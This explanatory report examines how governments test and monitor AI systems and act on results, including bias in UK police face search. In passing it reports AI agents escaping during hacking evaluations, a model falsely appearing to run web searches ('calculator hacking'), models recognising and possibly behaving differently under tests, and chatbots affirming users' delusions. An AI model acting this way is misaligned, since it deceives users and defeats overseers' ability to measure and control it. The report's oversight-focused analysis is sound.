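- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders. Liability would matter most after release, and evaluators inside a company could in principle follow a model into use. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start.

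None of the three bills is law, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce any that haven't passed before the new Congress begins in January 2027. They also concern only advanced models, so a state that wanted to test the face search tool in its police stations would need another source of authority.

### Trade secrets

Companies object that deep access puts their most valuable property at risk. A rival that obtained a model's weights could offer the same service without paying for training. Source code and training data can also reveal methods that took years to develop.

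This objection to most bias tests is weak, because a tester doesn't need the code to compare selection rates or to check whether a chatbot answers as accurately in Polish as in English. The objection is much stronger when testers want weights or source code, so the EU sensibly allows access to the code of high-risk systems only as a last resort.

For general-purpose models, the EU relies more on controlling the testers. Outside experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain proper security. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, staff or money with an AI company, and check for contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. The company being tested can object to the choice. These checks protect secrets, but they could also shrink an already small pool of testers, since many people who understand the most advanced models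 have worked for the companies that build them.

### Users' privacy

Access to usage records raises a more serious problem, because they contain private information about users who never agreed to a test. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A government that could read those conversations to check for bias could also use them to find its critics. Whittlestone and Clark avoid this danger by not asking for usage records, but their approach can't show how a system treats real people.

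Bias testing also depends on knowing people's ethnicity, health or other sensitive details, so some British recruitment companies resorted to guessing them. The EU's July amendments let companies use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data is inadequate, nobody else receives the sensitive data, and the company deletes it once it has corrected the bias. These protections are reasonable, though the ban on sharing and the duty to delete could make it hard for an outsider to repeat the company's test.

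One option may be to run the test where the data is held. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for this. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as testing AI systems even when the data, the model or the test questions must stay confidential. For example, a tester could send an employer a program that compares selection rates for men and women. The employer would run it on its own computers and return only the two rates, not the applicants' files.

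Even if testers see only results, they can still learn about individuals. Suppose a tester asks how many of 50 applicants a tool rejected, and the answer is 21. If the tester then asks about the same applicants without Maria and the answer is 20, the tool must have rejected Maria. The software can prevent this by limiting the questions or adding a small random error to each answer, but the error distorts results most for small groups. If it can shift a count by up to 5, a group with 300 successes among 1,000 applicants would show a rate between 29.5 and 30.5 percent. A group with 6 successes among 20 could show anything from 5 to 55 percent, a range too wide for detecting bias.

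The method also makes the tester rely on the employer, who could omit unfavorable records before running the program. A regulator would need the power to check a few original files. CAISI's agreement doesn't provide that power, because it covers research and will inform voluntary standards.

### The security of what testers hold

A government that collects powerful models, working jailbreaks and lists of unfixed flaws becomes an attractive target for spies and criminals. A stolen copy of a closed model would be as hard to recall as an open-weight one.

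Testers can reduce this risk by leaving the weights on the developer's computers and working through a secure connection, but the developer may then be able to watch the tests. The EU has the power to switch off logging to prevent this, but a company that keeps no record of the tester's activity may not notice if someone steals the login. As a compromise, a third party could keep the records and open them only after a suspected break-in.

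The tests can be dangerous. Hacking evaluations often run an agent with few safeguards and tell it to break into systems, and last summer's escapes happened at two of the best-resourced AI companies. A government laboratory with a smaller budget should assume that an escape could happen there too. NIST reports that CAISI's successor has published practices for preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

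The risk also grows with the number of governments that hold sensitive material. If 11 countries each keep a copy of a model, a thief can target the worst-protected one. Governments could instead share the work, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and pass on results rather than weights. But a country that relied on another's test would have to trust the other country's methods, and might never learn how the model performs in its own language.

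## How could one-off tests become continuous monitoring?

Governments have run most of the tests described so far only once, on one version of a system. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to repeat such tests often enough to notice changes. A government with access to a system still has to decide which tests to repeat, how often to repeat them, and how big a change in the results must be to count as real.

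### How quickly a result goes out of date

A chatbot's behaviour can change sharply within two months while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play users with conspiracy theories or symptoms of mania, and counted the chatbot's good behaviours, such as suggesting outside help, and bad ones, such as treating a delusion as true. In the first test, in August 2025, the version of ChatGPT-5 that OpenAI supplied to programmers showed about ten times as many bad behaviours as good ones. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed.

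The comparison is based on only 14 conversations, each 20 turns long. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both months, so the change was probably in ChatGPT-5 and not in the test. Repeating the test revealed that change, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they conclude that safety tests are close to useless if the product can change the next day.

A newer version of a model can be less safe than an older one. *DelusionEval* (2026) ran the same test on a series of OpenAI's models. The rate of delusional behaviour rose from 32.3 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 15.6 percent for GPT-5.4. An official who had tested only GPT-4 Turbo would have underestimated the problem in the next two models.

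A test result can also go out of date because people start using a system differently. Kirgis and colleagues cite an OpenAI analysis from September 2025, which found that 70 percent of consumers' ChatGPT use was unrelated to work and that this share had grown quickly. A test made up of office tasks would have covered a shrinking share of what people did with ChatGPT.

Giving a model new tools creates new ways for it to fail. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a fault at OpenAI that they call calculator hacking. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had carried out a search. Testers could not have found this fault without giving the model a browser.

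Customers also change models by training them further. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites research in which further training on harmless examples weakened a model's safety training. A company that adapts a chatbot this way needs to test its own version.

### What a standing programme needs

Testers need a fixed set of questions, because otherwise they can't tell whether a different result comes from a change in the system or a change in the questions. But the fixed set loses its value if the company trains on it, so each round should also include some new, unpublished questions.

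Suppose a chatbot's score on the fixed questions rises from 80 to 95 percent, but it gets only 80 percent on the fresh ones. The company may have trained on the fixed set, or the fresh questions may be harder. Testers can check by giving both sets to an open-weight model they keep unchanged on their own computers. If that model does equally well on both, training on the fixed set is the more likely explanation.

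Kaplan recommends first taking two samples of answers from the same version of a system and treating any difference between them as noise. In a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that Kaplan cites, one model gave a different answer to 2.8 percent of repeated questions and the other to 7.0 percent. If 5 percent of answers changed after an update, that could be a real change in the first model but ordinary variation in the second.

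A regular schedule catches changes that nobody announces. If a harmful change happens at a random time, a monthly test will find it after about two weeks on average, and a yearly test after six months, provided the test is sensitive enough. Some events should also trigger an extra test straight away:

- The company announces an update or connects the system to a new tool.
- A new group of people starts using the system, such as children.
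- Several people report the same kind of failure.

Finally, testers need to record exactly what they tested, including the date, tools and settings, because the model's name is not enough to identify it. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o referred people to outside help 40 times as often in the ordinary chat window as in the version for programmers, even though OpenAI offers the programmers' version so that people can evaluate the chat version.

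Settings can matter just as much. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which an operator can switch off to save money. Kaplan trained one such model on medical advice, some of it harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, its behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan tested only one small model of this kind and deliberately trained it on harmful advice, so the effect may be weaker elsewhere. Still, a hospital that runs a model with reasoning off shouldn't rely on a test done with reasoning on.

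### What practitioners told NIST

Rao and colleagues studied why so little of this monitoring happens. In spring 2025 they held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and they reviewed 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own difficulties.

| Category | Question | A difficulty people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct answers for comparison arrive late or never |
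| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Records are scattered across many computers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Mostly unhappy users answer pop-up surveys |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | A model may behave better under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Many organisations don't check for breaches of their terms of service |
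| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit society? | A harm spread over thousands of people may be invisible in any one case |

They also list five obstacles that affect every category:

- **Methods:** There are few agreed standards. For example, each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria.
- **Visibility:** Testers often lack basic information. An employer can't monitor AI that its staff use through personal accounts.
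- **Pace:** Vendors add features to existing products before customers have worked out how to monitor them.
- **Incentives:** Customers may see no reason to pay extra for monitoring, so vendors have little reason to build it.
- **Resources:** Monitoring is expensive, especially when an AI agent works on long tasks.

The study collects opinions and doesn't test any way of monitoring, so it can't show which obstacle matters most. However, human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published research, while security made up a smaller share. Researchers may be neglecting how people use these systems, although the difference could also reflect who came to the workshops.

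A government could remove some of these obstacles without new science, for example by requiring its departments to report incidents in a shared format and by paying for monitoring in its contracts.

### Connecting data on use with data on harm

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should connect information about where companies use AI models, what people do with the resulting applications, and what harm follows. They suggest nine data points to start with and give a drawback for each.

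| Data point | What it could show | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Model use** | | |
| Number of users and total use | Which applications are growing | Too coarse to show much alone |
| Use by industry | Whether a critical industry relies too heavily on AI | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Use by region | How AI affects local economies | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
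| Time out of service | Harm from interruptions | Competition already encourages reliability |
| **Application use** | | |
| Purpose of requests, such as CV screening or therapy | Which uses regulators should examine first | May reveal business opportunities to rivals |
| Use of tools, such as a web browser | How far AI can act by itself | The choice of tools may be a trade secret |
| Anonymised chat logs, with consent | Flattery, over-reliance and failed safeguards | Privacy, and people who consent may not be typical |
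| **Incidents** | | |
| Refused requests and closed accounts | How much misuse there is | Companies may look less hard for misuse |
| Incident reports | How to prevent repeated failures | Cost, and disputes over what counts |

Connecting complaints to usage data can reverse a regulator's priorities. Suppose a regulator receives 60 complaints about AI that screens CVs and 20 about AI that screens tenants. If the tools screened three million CVs and 100,000 tenants, there were 20 complaints per million CVs and 200 per million tenants. The regulator should probably examine the tenant tools first, unless rejected tenants are much more likely to complain than rejected job applicants.

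Stein and colleagues suggest that governments begin with voluntary requests and make some reporting compulsory later. They point to Britain's Office for National Statistics, which already receives combined payment data from private companies and can legally require businesses to answer surveys. This approach would miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. That gap matters more now than in 2024 because these models have become much better at hacking.

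### How many tests are enough?

A system can pass thousands of tests and still fail often in use. The 3/N rule of thumb from the face recognition tests applies here too. At 95 percent confidence, the highest plausible failure rate, p, is the one that would give a system a 5 percent chance of passing n independent tests in a row:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tests with no failures | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in ten million uses |
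|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

Detecting a change also takes many tests. If p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one, the number of cases needed in each round is about:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The figure 7.85 corresponds to a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change, known as the test's power. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 cases in each round, the same number as for an uplift study with those rates.

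Asking the same questions in both rounds can reduce this number, because the tester can see exactly which answers got worse. The reduction is largest when the new version fails every question the old one failed, plus some others. In that case, about 800 questions are enough.

Repeating a test also makes a false alarm more likely. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each month, a system that never changes has a 46 percent chance of setting off at least one in a year. Lowering the monthly chance to 1 percent reduces the yearly chance to about 11 percent. Testers would then need about 3,400 cases in each round to stay as likely to detect a real change. They could also confirm each alarm with a second test before acting on it.

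Checking 2,300 answers at five minutes each would take one person about 190 hours, so testers often use another AI model as a grader. Graders make mistakes, but Kaplan argues that the mistakes largely cancel out when the same grader judges a system before and after a change. Testers should keep the old answers so that they can regrade everything if they replace the grader.

### Why testers should state their statistical model

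The formulas above assume independent tests. Suppose a tester asks 300 questions ten times each, and the system always answers a given question the same way. The 3,000 tests then give only 300 independent results. If the system passes them all, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 percent, ten times the upper limit for 3,000 independent tests.

NIST AI 800-3, published in February 2026, deals with this problem. NIST's *New Report* explains that it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a system does on the questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on all similar questions. Suppose a chatbot answers 200 questions ten times each, getting 160 right every time and the other 40 wrong every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 80 percent, with almost no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is also about 80 percent, but with a margin of error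 of about 5.5 points either way, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder.

NIST found pairs of language models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalized accuracy did not. An official comparing two versions of a chatbot could therefore correctly report, from the same data, either that one was worse or that there was no clear difference, depending on which kind of accuracy they used.

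NIST also demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the systems' ability and the questions' difficulty together, as CAISI's ability scale does. NIST tried it on results from 22 language models on three public tests, and it often gave a more precise estimate than a simple average. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions about the questions. If testers state which statistical model they used, others can check those assumptions and are less likely to mistake a new method of analysis for a change in the system.

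### When a model recognises a test

Adding questions to a test can't correct for a model that behaves differently while being tested. This problem mainly affects language models, because a face recognition algorithm only compares photographs. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 AI models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones, so models may keep getting better at recognizing tests.

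Williams and colleagues got an even starker result with GPT-5.2, which labelled at least 98.9 percent of the records from each kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations. The tests were often recognisable from exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py".

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily behave differently during one. Kaplan cites a 2026 study in which models that said they were in a test behaved much as they did otherwise. But other researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, so the danger is real. This can distort results in either direction, since a model may behave well because it is being watched, or badly because a simulation has no real consequences.

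Some evaluators already refuse to draw conclusions from such tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because the model too often mentioned being in a test. The AI news site Transformer reports that Apollo Research, which tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, said the model's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way. OpenAI added a similar warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it.

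### Testing with real conversations

Data from real use helps because it doesn't come from a test that the model could recognise. The simplest method is to grade a random sample of past conversations. Williams and colleagues adapted this to predict how a new model would behave. They took the beginnings of real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted the failures. GPT-5.2 classified these simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as it did real ones.

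They compared such predictions with what happened after several releases, using about 1.3 million conversations in all. When a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. For the types of failure that OpenAI also tested with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for predictions based on those prompts.

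The method also made large errors, such as predicting 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 when the true figure was 35.2. Overall, it did no better than assuming each failure would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Last month's rate is often a good guide to this month's, so monitoring is most useful for catching the exceptions.

A government without access to private conversations can use public ones. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested the method on WildChat, a collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. For three recent models, the estimated failure rates were on average within about a factor of three of the true rates. The estimates were much worse for failures linked to AI agents, which hardly appear in WildChat.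 A government could pay for a newer collection that includes agents.

All of these researchers worked at OpenAI and used its models as graders, so someone outside the company should repeat the work. Governments can also use their own staff's conversations with AI. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the institute used its staff's real sessions with a coding agent to check whether its tests looked realistic, and any ministry whose staff use AI could do the same.

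Very rare failures, such as serious misuse, may not appear even in a large sample of real conversations. OpenAI considers purpose-built tests better for risks that are rare but severe. A government worried about a model helping with biological weapons should therefore keep running those tests, even though the model may recognise them as tests.

### What incident reports add

An incident report can reveal a harm that nobody thought to test for, but the number of reports doesn't show how common the harm is. If complaints about a benefits chatbot double from 30 to 60 in six months while its number of users triples, complaints per user have fallen by a third. A newspaper story can also prompt more people to complain. Participants in NIST's workshops warned that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Even compulsory reports, such as those for driverless car crashes, can't be used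 to calculate a rate unless someone also records how much people use the system.

Repeated tests, by contrast, give a failure rate, but only for failures someone thought to look for. Scores on a monthly test of the chatbot's answers about who qualifies for a benefit would stay perfect even if the chatbot began to discourage people from appealing against decisions.

Stein and colleagues advise governments to decide first whether incident reports are meant for learning or for holding companies to account. The choice matters because a company that fears a fine may report less. They note that reporting in healthcare works best when each type of incident leads to a standard response. A government could start cheaply by collecting cases from public sources. It could later require companies to report major incidents and appoint an ombudsman to take complaints from citizens.

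A government can then use each new kind of incident to improve its tests. Suppose a claimant reports that the benefits chatbot told her to drop a valid appeal. Testers could write 3,000 varied questions about appeals and find that the chatbot gives the same bad advice in response to 12 of them, a rate of 0.4 percent, with a plausible range of about 0.2 to 0.7 percent. They would add some of these questions to the fixed set and, after the repair, test the chatbot on 3,000 new ones. If it passed them all, the rate would probably be below 0.1 percent.

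## Do governments publish their findings and act on them?

A test result helps people only if someone acts on it, and outsiders can't press for action on a result they don't know about. In Britain, a government laboratory carefully measured bias in the police's main face search tool. The public learned of the problem more than a year after police chiefs did, and forces kept using the tool.

### What the laboratory found

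Police across the UK can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from a doorbell camera, and Cognitec's software returns the most similar faces. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, commissioned the test described in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

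The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women. When a volunteer's photograph was in the database, the software ranked it first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. In another 3,914 searches, the database had no photograph of the volunteer, so any match above the threshold was a false positive.

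At a threshold of 0.8, the groups had very different false positive rates:

| Person searched for | False positive rate | Errors per 10,000 searches |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% | 520 |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% | 10 |

These errors mostly endanger the person whose custody photograph is wrongly returned, who may become a suspect. That person usually belongs to the same group as the unidentified person in the submitted picture, so a search for an unknown Black woman mainly puts other Black women at risk.

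The gap between white people and the other two groups is too large to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. The 168 white volunteers account for roughly 1,600 of the searches, so a rate of 0.04 percent amounts to about one false positive. Press reports that the software misidentifies Black women almost 100 times as often as white women therefore depend on about one error among the white women. The rate for Black women could plausibly be from 5 to 15 percent.

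The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, which gives every search more chances of a false positive. Its mix of people is different too. In the arrest figures the laboratory used, white men made up 69 percent of arrests and Black women 1 percent. A search for a white man would therefore compare him with many more similar faces than in the test, which could narrow the gap. The test is good evidence that the software is biased, but it can't be used to predict how many errors police searches produce.

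The laboratory estimated whom the algorithm would wrongly return if the people police searched for had the same demographic mix as those arrest figures. At a lower threshold of 0.7, Black women would make up 9 percent of the top-ranked false positives, nine times their share of arrests. White men would make up 29 percent, less than half their share. The laboratory points out that whom police search for can affect this balance more than the algorithm does. That is true of the totals, but it doesn't make the algorithm fair to the Black women in the database.

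### Why police chiefs reversed the fix

A higher threshold would have removed most of the false positives. At 0.85, the software produced only about 20 false positives per 10,000 searches, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. It still found 97.4 percent of the people who were in the database. At 0.9 it made no false positives, but it introduced a different unequal error, finding only 83 percent of Black men compared with 90.5 percent of white men.

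Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which significantly reduced the bias, according to its documents. It reversed the decision the next month because forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent.

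That is a much bigger loss than the laboratory's results at 0.85 would suggest. This is probably because the volunteers' photographs were clear, while police often have a poor still from a security camera, which can score low even when the match is right.

But the fall from 56 to 14 percent does not show how many useful leads the police lost. Out of 1,000 searches, 560 returned at least one face before the change and 140 after it. Some of the other 420 would have returned the right person, and some only strangers. Counting both as leads makes inaccurate software look productive. The police could have rerun searches from solved cases at both thresholds, counted how often the culprit disappeared from the results, and weighed these losses against the number of innocent people the higher threshold protected.

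The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use, but the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) states that, at the police's setting, the software returns the right person in over 99 percent of searches for someone in the database. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, so the police are probably using a setting that produces at least as many false positives as the table shows.

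The laboratory had no power over this decision, and the people who wanted more leads also decided how much bias to accept. According to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces on behalf of the council, and the Home Office issues no guidance on it.

### Who knew, and when

Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022 had already found more false positives for women than for men, and differences between racial groups. The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), told Parliament in *Police* that the Home Office received the laboratory's first findings in March 2024, that ministers learned of the bias that October, and that the final report arrived in April 2025. The Home Office published it on 4 December 2025. Police make around 25,000 searches a month, so they made nearly 200,000 between the final report's arrival and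 its publication.

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, learned of the bias only about a week before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Another minister, Lord Hanson, told Parliament in *Biometrics* (2025) that the Home Office had briefed the ICO before publication. Both accounts can be true, but with a week's notice the ICO could not influence a decision police chiefs had made more than a year earlier.

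Several elected officials who oversee the police were also critical. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was "more by luck than design". They added that policing could not be left to "mark its own homework".

The results of an earlier, more favourable test came out with less delay. The laboratory had tested a different algorithm for two police forces, using photographs collected in 2022, and the police published the results in April 2023. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) reported that searches of stored images showed no variation between groups. Two reports are too few to prove that officials hold back bad news, but governments would remove the suspicion by setting a publication date before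 each test begins.

### The official response

The Home Office's main defence is that people make the decisions, not the software. A trained operator looks at the faces the software returns, an investigating officer checks any match the operator confirms, and police must then look for other evidence. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance. The Home Office bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use these searches.

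Human checks are a sensible safeguard, but the laboratory deliberately left them out of its test, so its report can't show how much of the bias they remove. The inspectorate's findings, published in November 2026, suggest that the checks are not reliable. Candelario (2026), writing for the face recognition company CaraComp, reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74 percent returned at least one possible match. Inspectors found that some officers relied too heavily on these matches without checking them enough. They also found that forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so the people in those photographs can still come up as false positives.

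Poor records also make it hard to know whether anyone has been harmed, because a force that keeps no record that a search led to an arrest will undercount wrongful arrests. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the home secretary about allegations that face recognition errors had led to the arrest of innocent men from ethnic minorities, in one case after the laboratory's report was published. The committee asked how the Home Office was counting such arrests.

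### The replacement algorithm

The new algorithm, from the company Idemia, did much better on the same photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) found that the algorithm made no errors of either kind for any group at thresholds from 3052 to 3981 on Idemia's scale.

Outside that range, the algorithm's accuracy differed between demographic groups. At a much higher threshold, it found 95.3 percent of Black men but only 90.2 percent of Black women. At a lower threshold, people in their twenties had nearly three times as many false positives as people over 41. The human rights committee therefore asked whether the police would have to stay within the unbiased settings. The question was reasonable because police chiefs had already chosen a biased setting once.

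In November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* described the new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". The test doesn't support such a strong claim. It included only 60 Black women, so even if it produced no errors, up to about 5 percent of Black women could be prone to false positives at the settings tested. The laboratory also used clear photographs and a small database. Before forces adopt the algorithm, the Home Office should test it on real police images and the full database.

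The replacement has been slow to arrive. In December 2025 the Home Office planned to test it early in 2026, but its November announcement said forces could adopt it "from next year". Most forces will therefore have used the old software for more than two years after police chiefs learned of its bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec released that version in 2020 and has updated its algorithm several times since. Switching to a newer version might have been quicker, although the laboratory would have had to test that too.

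The government also plans a new law and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The law would make clear that police technologies need independent testing for bias. But the national database's algorithm had an independent test, and the police kept using it anyway. A duty to test would not have prevented this, but a duty to publish the results by a set date and to use only settings that passed might have.

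Some police forces act on problems without being told to. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) reports that Essex Police paused its live face recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera, after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias.

### Does publicity make companies fix their products?

The best-known evidence that publicity works comes from *Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up to *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini used the same photographs of members of parliament to retest the software of the three companies named in the first audit and to test that of two others, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results in the first audit.

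| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in 2017 | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies named in the first audit released new versions within seven months, and these made far fewer errors. In 2018, the two companies that the first audit left out did worse than any of those three. Academics achieved these improvements with 1,270 photographs and no legal powers, which is encouraging for a government with a small budget.

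The comparison can't prove that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The comparison also covers only five companies, and the researchers did not choose at random which ones to name. They had sent the companies their results before publishing them, so private notice may have caused some of the improvement. Because the second audit reused the first one's photographs, it can't show whether the software improved as much on other kinds of pictures.

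When customers run the software themselves, a developer's improvements do not reach people until those customers install them. British police were still running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software years later, whereas Microsoft could update an online service for every customer at once. For software like Cognitec's, publicity has to put pressure on the customer as well as the developer, so a published test should name both.

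Publicity also works only on organisations that care about their reputation with the people who read the results. An employer may stop buying a hiring tool after a bad headline. But a developer that gives its model away has fewer sales to lose, and a high hacking score may attract criminals to the model.

### What the US centre has stopped publishing

An Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the budget of the US government's AI testing centre at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, that would pay for 33 people and leave almost nothing for computers.

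The centre, now called CAISSI, also lacks a permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as well. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

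Supporters say that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. It might also make officials more likely to use the centre's findings, which would address Whittlestone and Clark's fear of a measurement body unconnected to decisions. But critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

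In the same story, published on 8 November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. NIST's list of the centre's releases suggests that the halt was not complete. The centre published its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with Britain on 23 July and its assessment of GLM-5.3 in September. Under its new name, it has since released advice on preparing for incidents and, on 24 November, the draft guidance on uplift studies.

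Both of those later releases, however, are guidance on how to test AI. NIST lists no assessment of any model after GLM-5.3, so the centre has published no new test results since the Associated Press story.

Published assessments of American models stopped much earlier. The last one on NIST's list is a joint test with Britain from late 2024, when the centre was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Since then, American models have appeared in its assessments mainly for comparison with Chinese ones. The centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, far more than NIST lists, so the public can't tell how many of the others found serious problems.

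### What should stay secret

Governments have good reasons to keep some findings private. Publishing a working jailbreak or an unfixed security flaw would immediately help attackers. Test questions also lose their value if companies can train on them. And if a government tests a model's ability to help with biological weapons, even describing which answers were correct could be dangerous.

Most of these reasons apply to the details of a test rather than its existence or its overall result. NIST keeps the photographs used in its face recognition tests secret but publishes the results. A government could do the same for a hijacking test by publishing the attack success rate, the date and the version tested, but not the attacks.

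When a company can repair a flaw, delaying publication usually works better than keeping the flaw secret permanently. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a problem before they publish it. Without a deadline, the company has less reason to hurry, because it can postpone publication until it has finished its repairs.

Findings about open-weight models are harder to disclose safely because nobody can repair every copy. A government may need to withhold a dangerous method for much longer, but it should still warn hospitals and other likely targets about what the model can do. Keeping the overall result secret too would do little to stop attackers, who can download the model and test it themselves.

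The case for secrecy is weakest for bias. Knowing that a search tool confuses Black women with one another doesn't help a burglar escape it. Revealing the police's threshold wouldn't help much either, since a burglar can't calculate what score a security camera picture will get. But someone the tool wrongly identifies needs to know about its errors to challenge the match. If the Home Office had applied a 90-day rule to the laboratory's final report, the public would have learned of the bias by the end of July 2025 instead of in December.

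If a government depends on voluntary access, a company may stop cooperating when it expects the government to name it and publicize every weakness. The government would then learn less, and so might the public. This is a stronger argument for giving testers legal powers than for withholding findings, because a company that has to give access can't make it conditional on secrecy.

### Does a government test its rivals more harshly?

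Every model named in NIST's recent list of assessments comes from a Chinese company. This could reflect national rivalry, and in his AI Action Plan the president did tell the centre to study Chinese models. The reason may also be practical, since the centre can download these models but needs American companies' agreement to examine theirs in depth.

The assessments do not all look hostile. CAISI's hijacking results for GLM-5.2 were mostly favourable, Britain helped test Kimi K3, and Japan's own tests of GLM-5.3 also found a large advance in hacking ability. It is therefore unlikely that CAISI, the American centre, invented the main findings about these models.

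Selective publication is the greater danger. Suppose a government tests ten foreign and ten domestic products and finds serious faults in four of each. If it publishes only the foreign results, those results may be accurate, but readers will conclude that foreign products are worse. CAISI's comparison of American models with DeepSeek, for example, left out Gemini 2.5 Pro, the American model that did worst in the Gray Swan hijacking competition.

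Unequal test conditions can have a similar effect. In CAISI's tests, for example, only the American models had their companies' filters on. A government could check for favouritism by publishing results for every product with filters on and with filters off, and by letting another country's testers repeat some of the tests.

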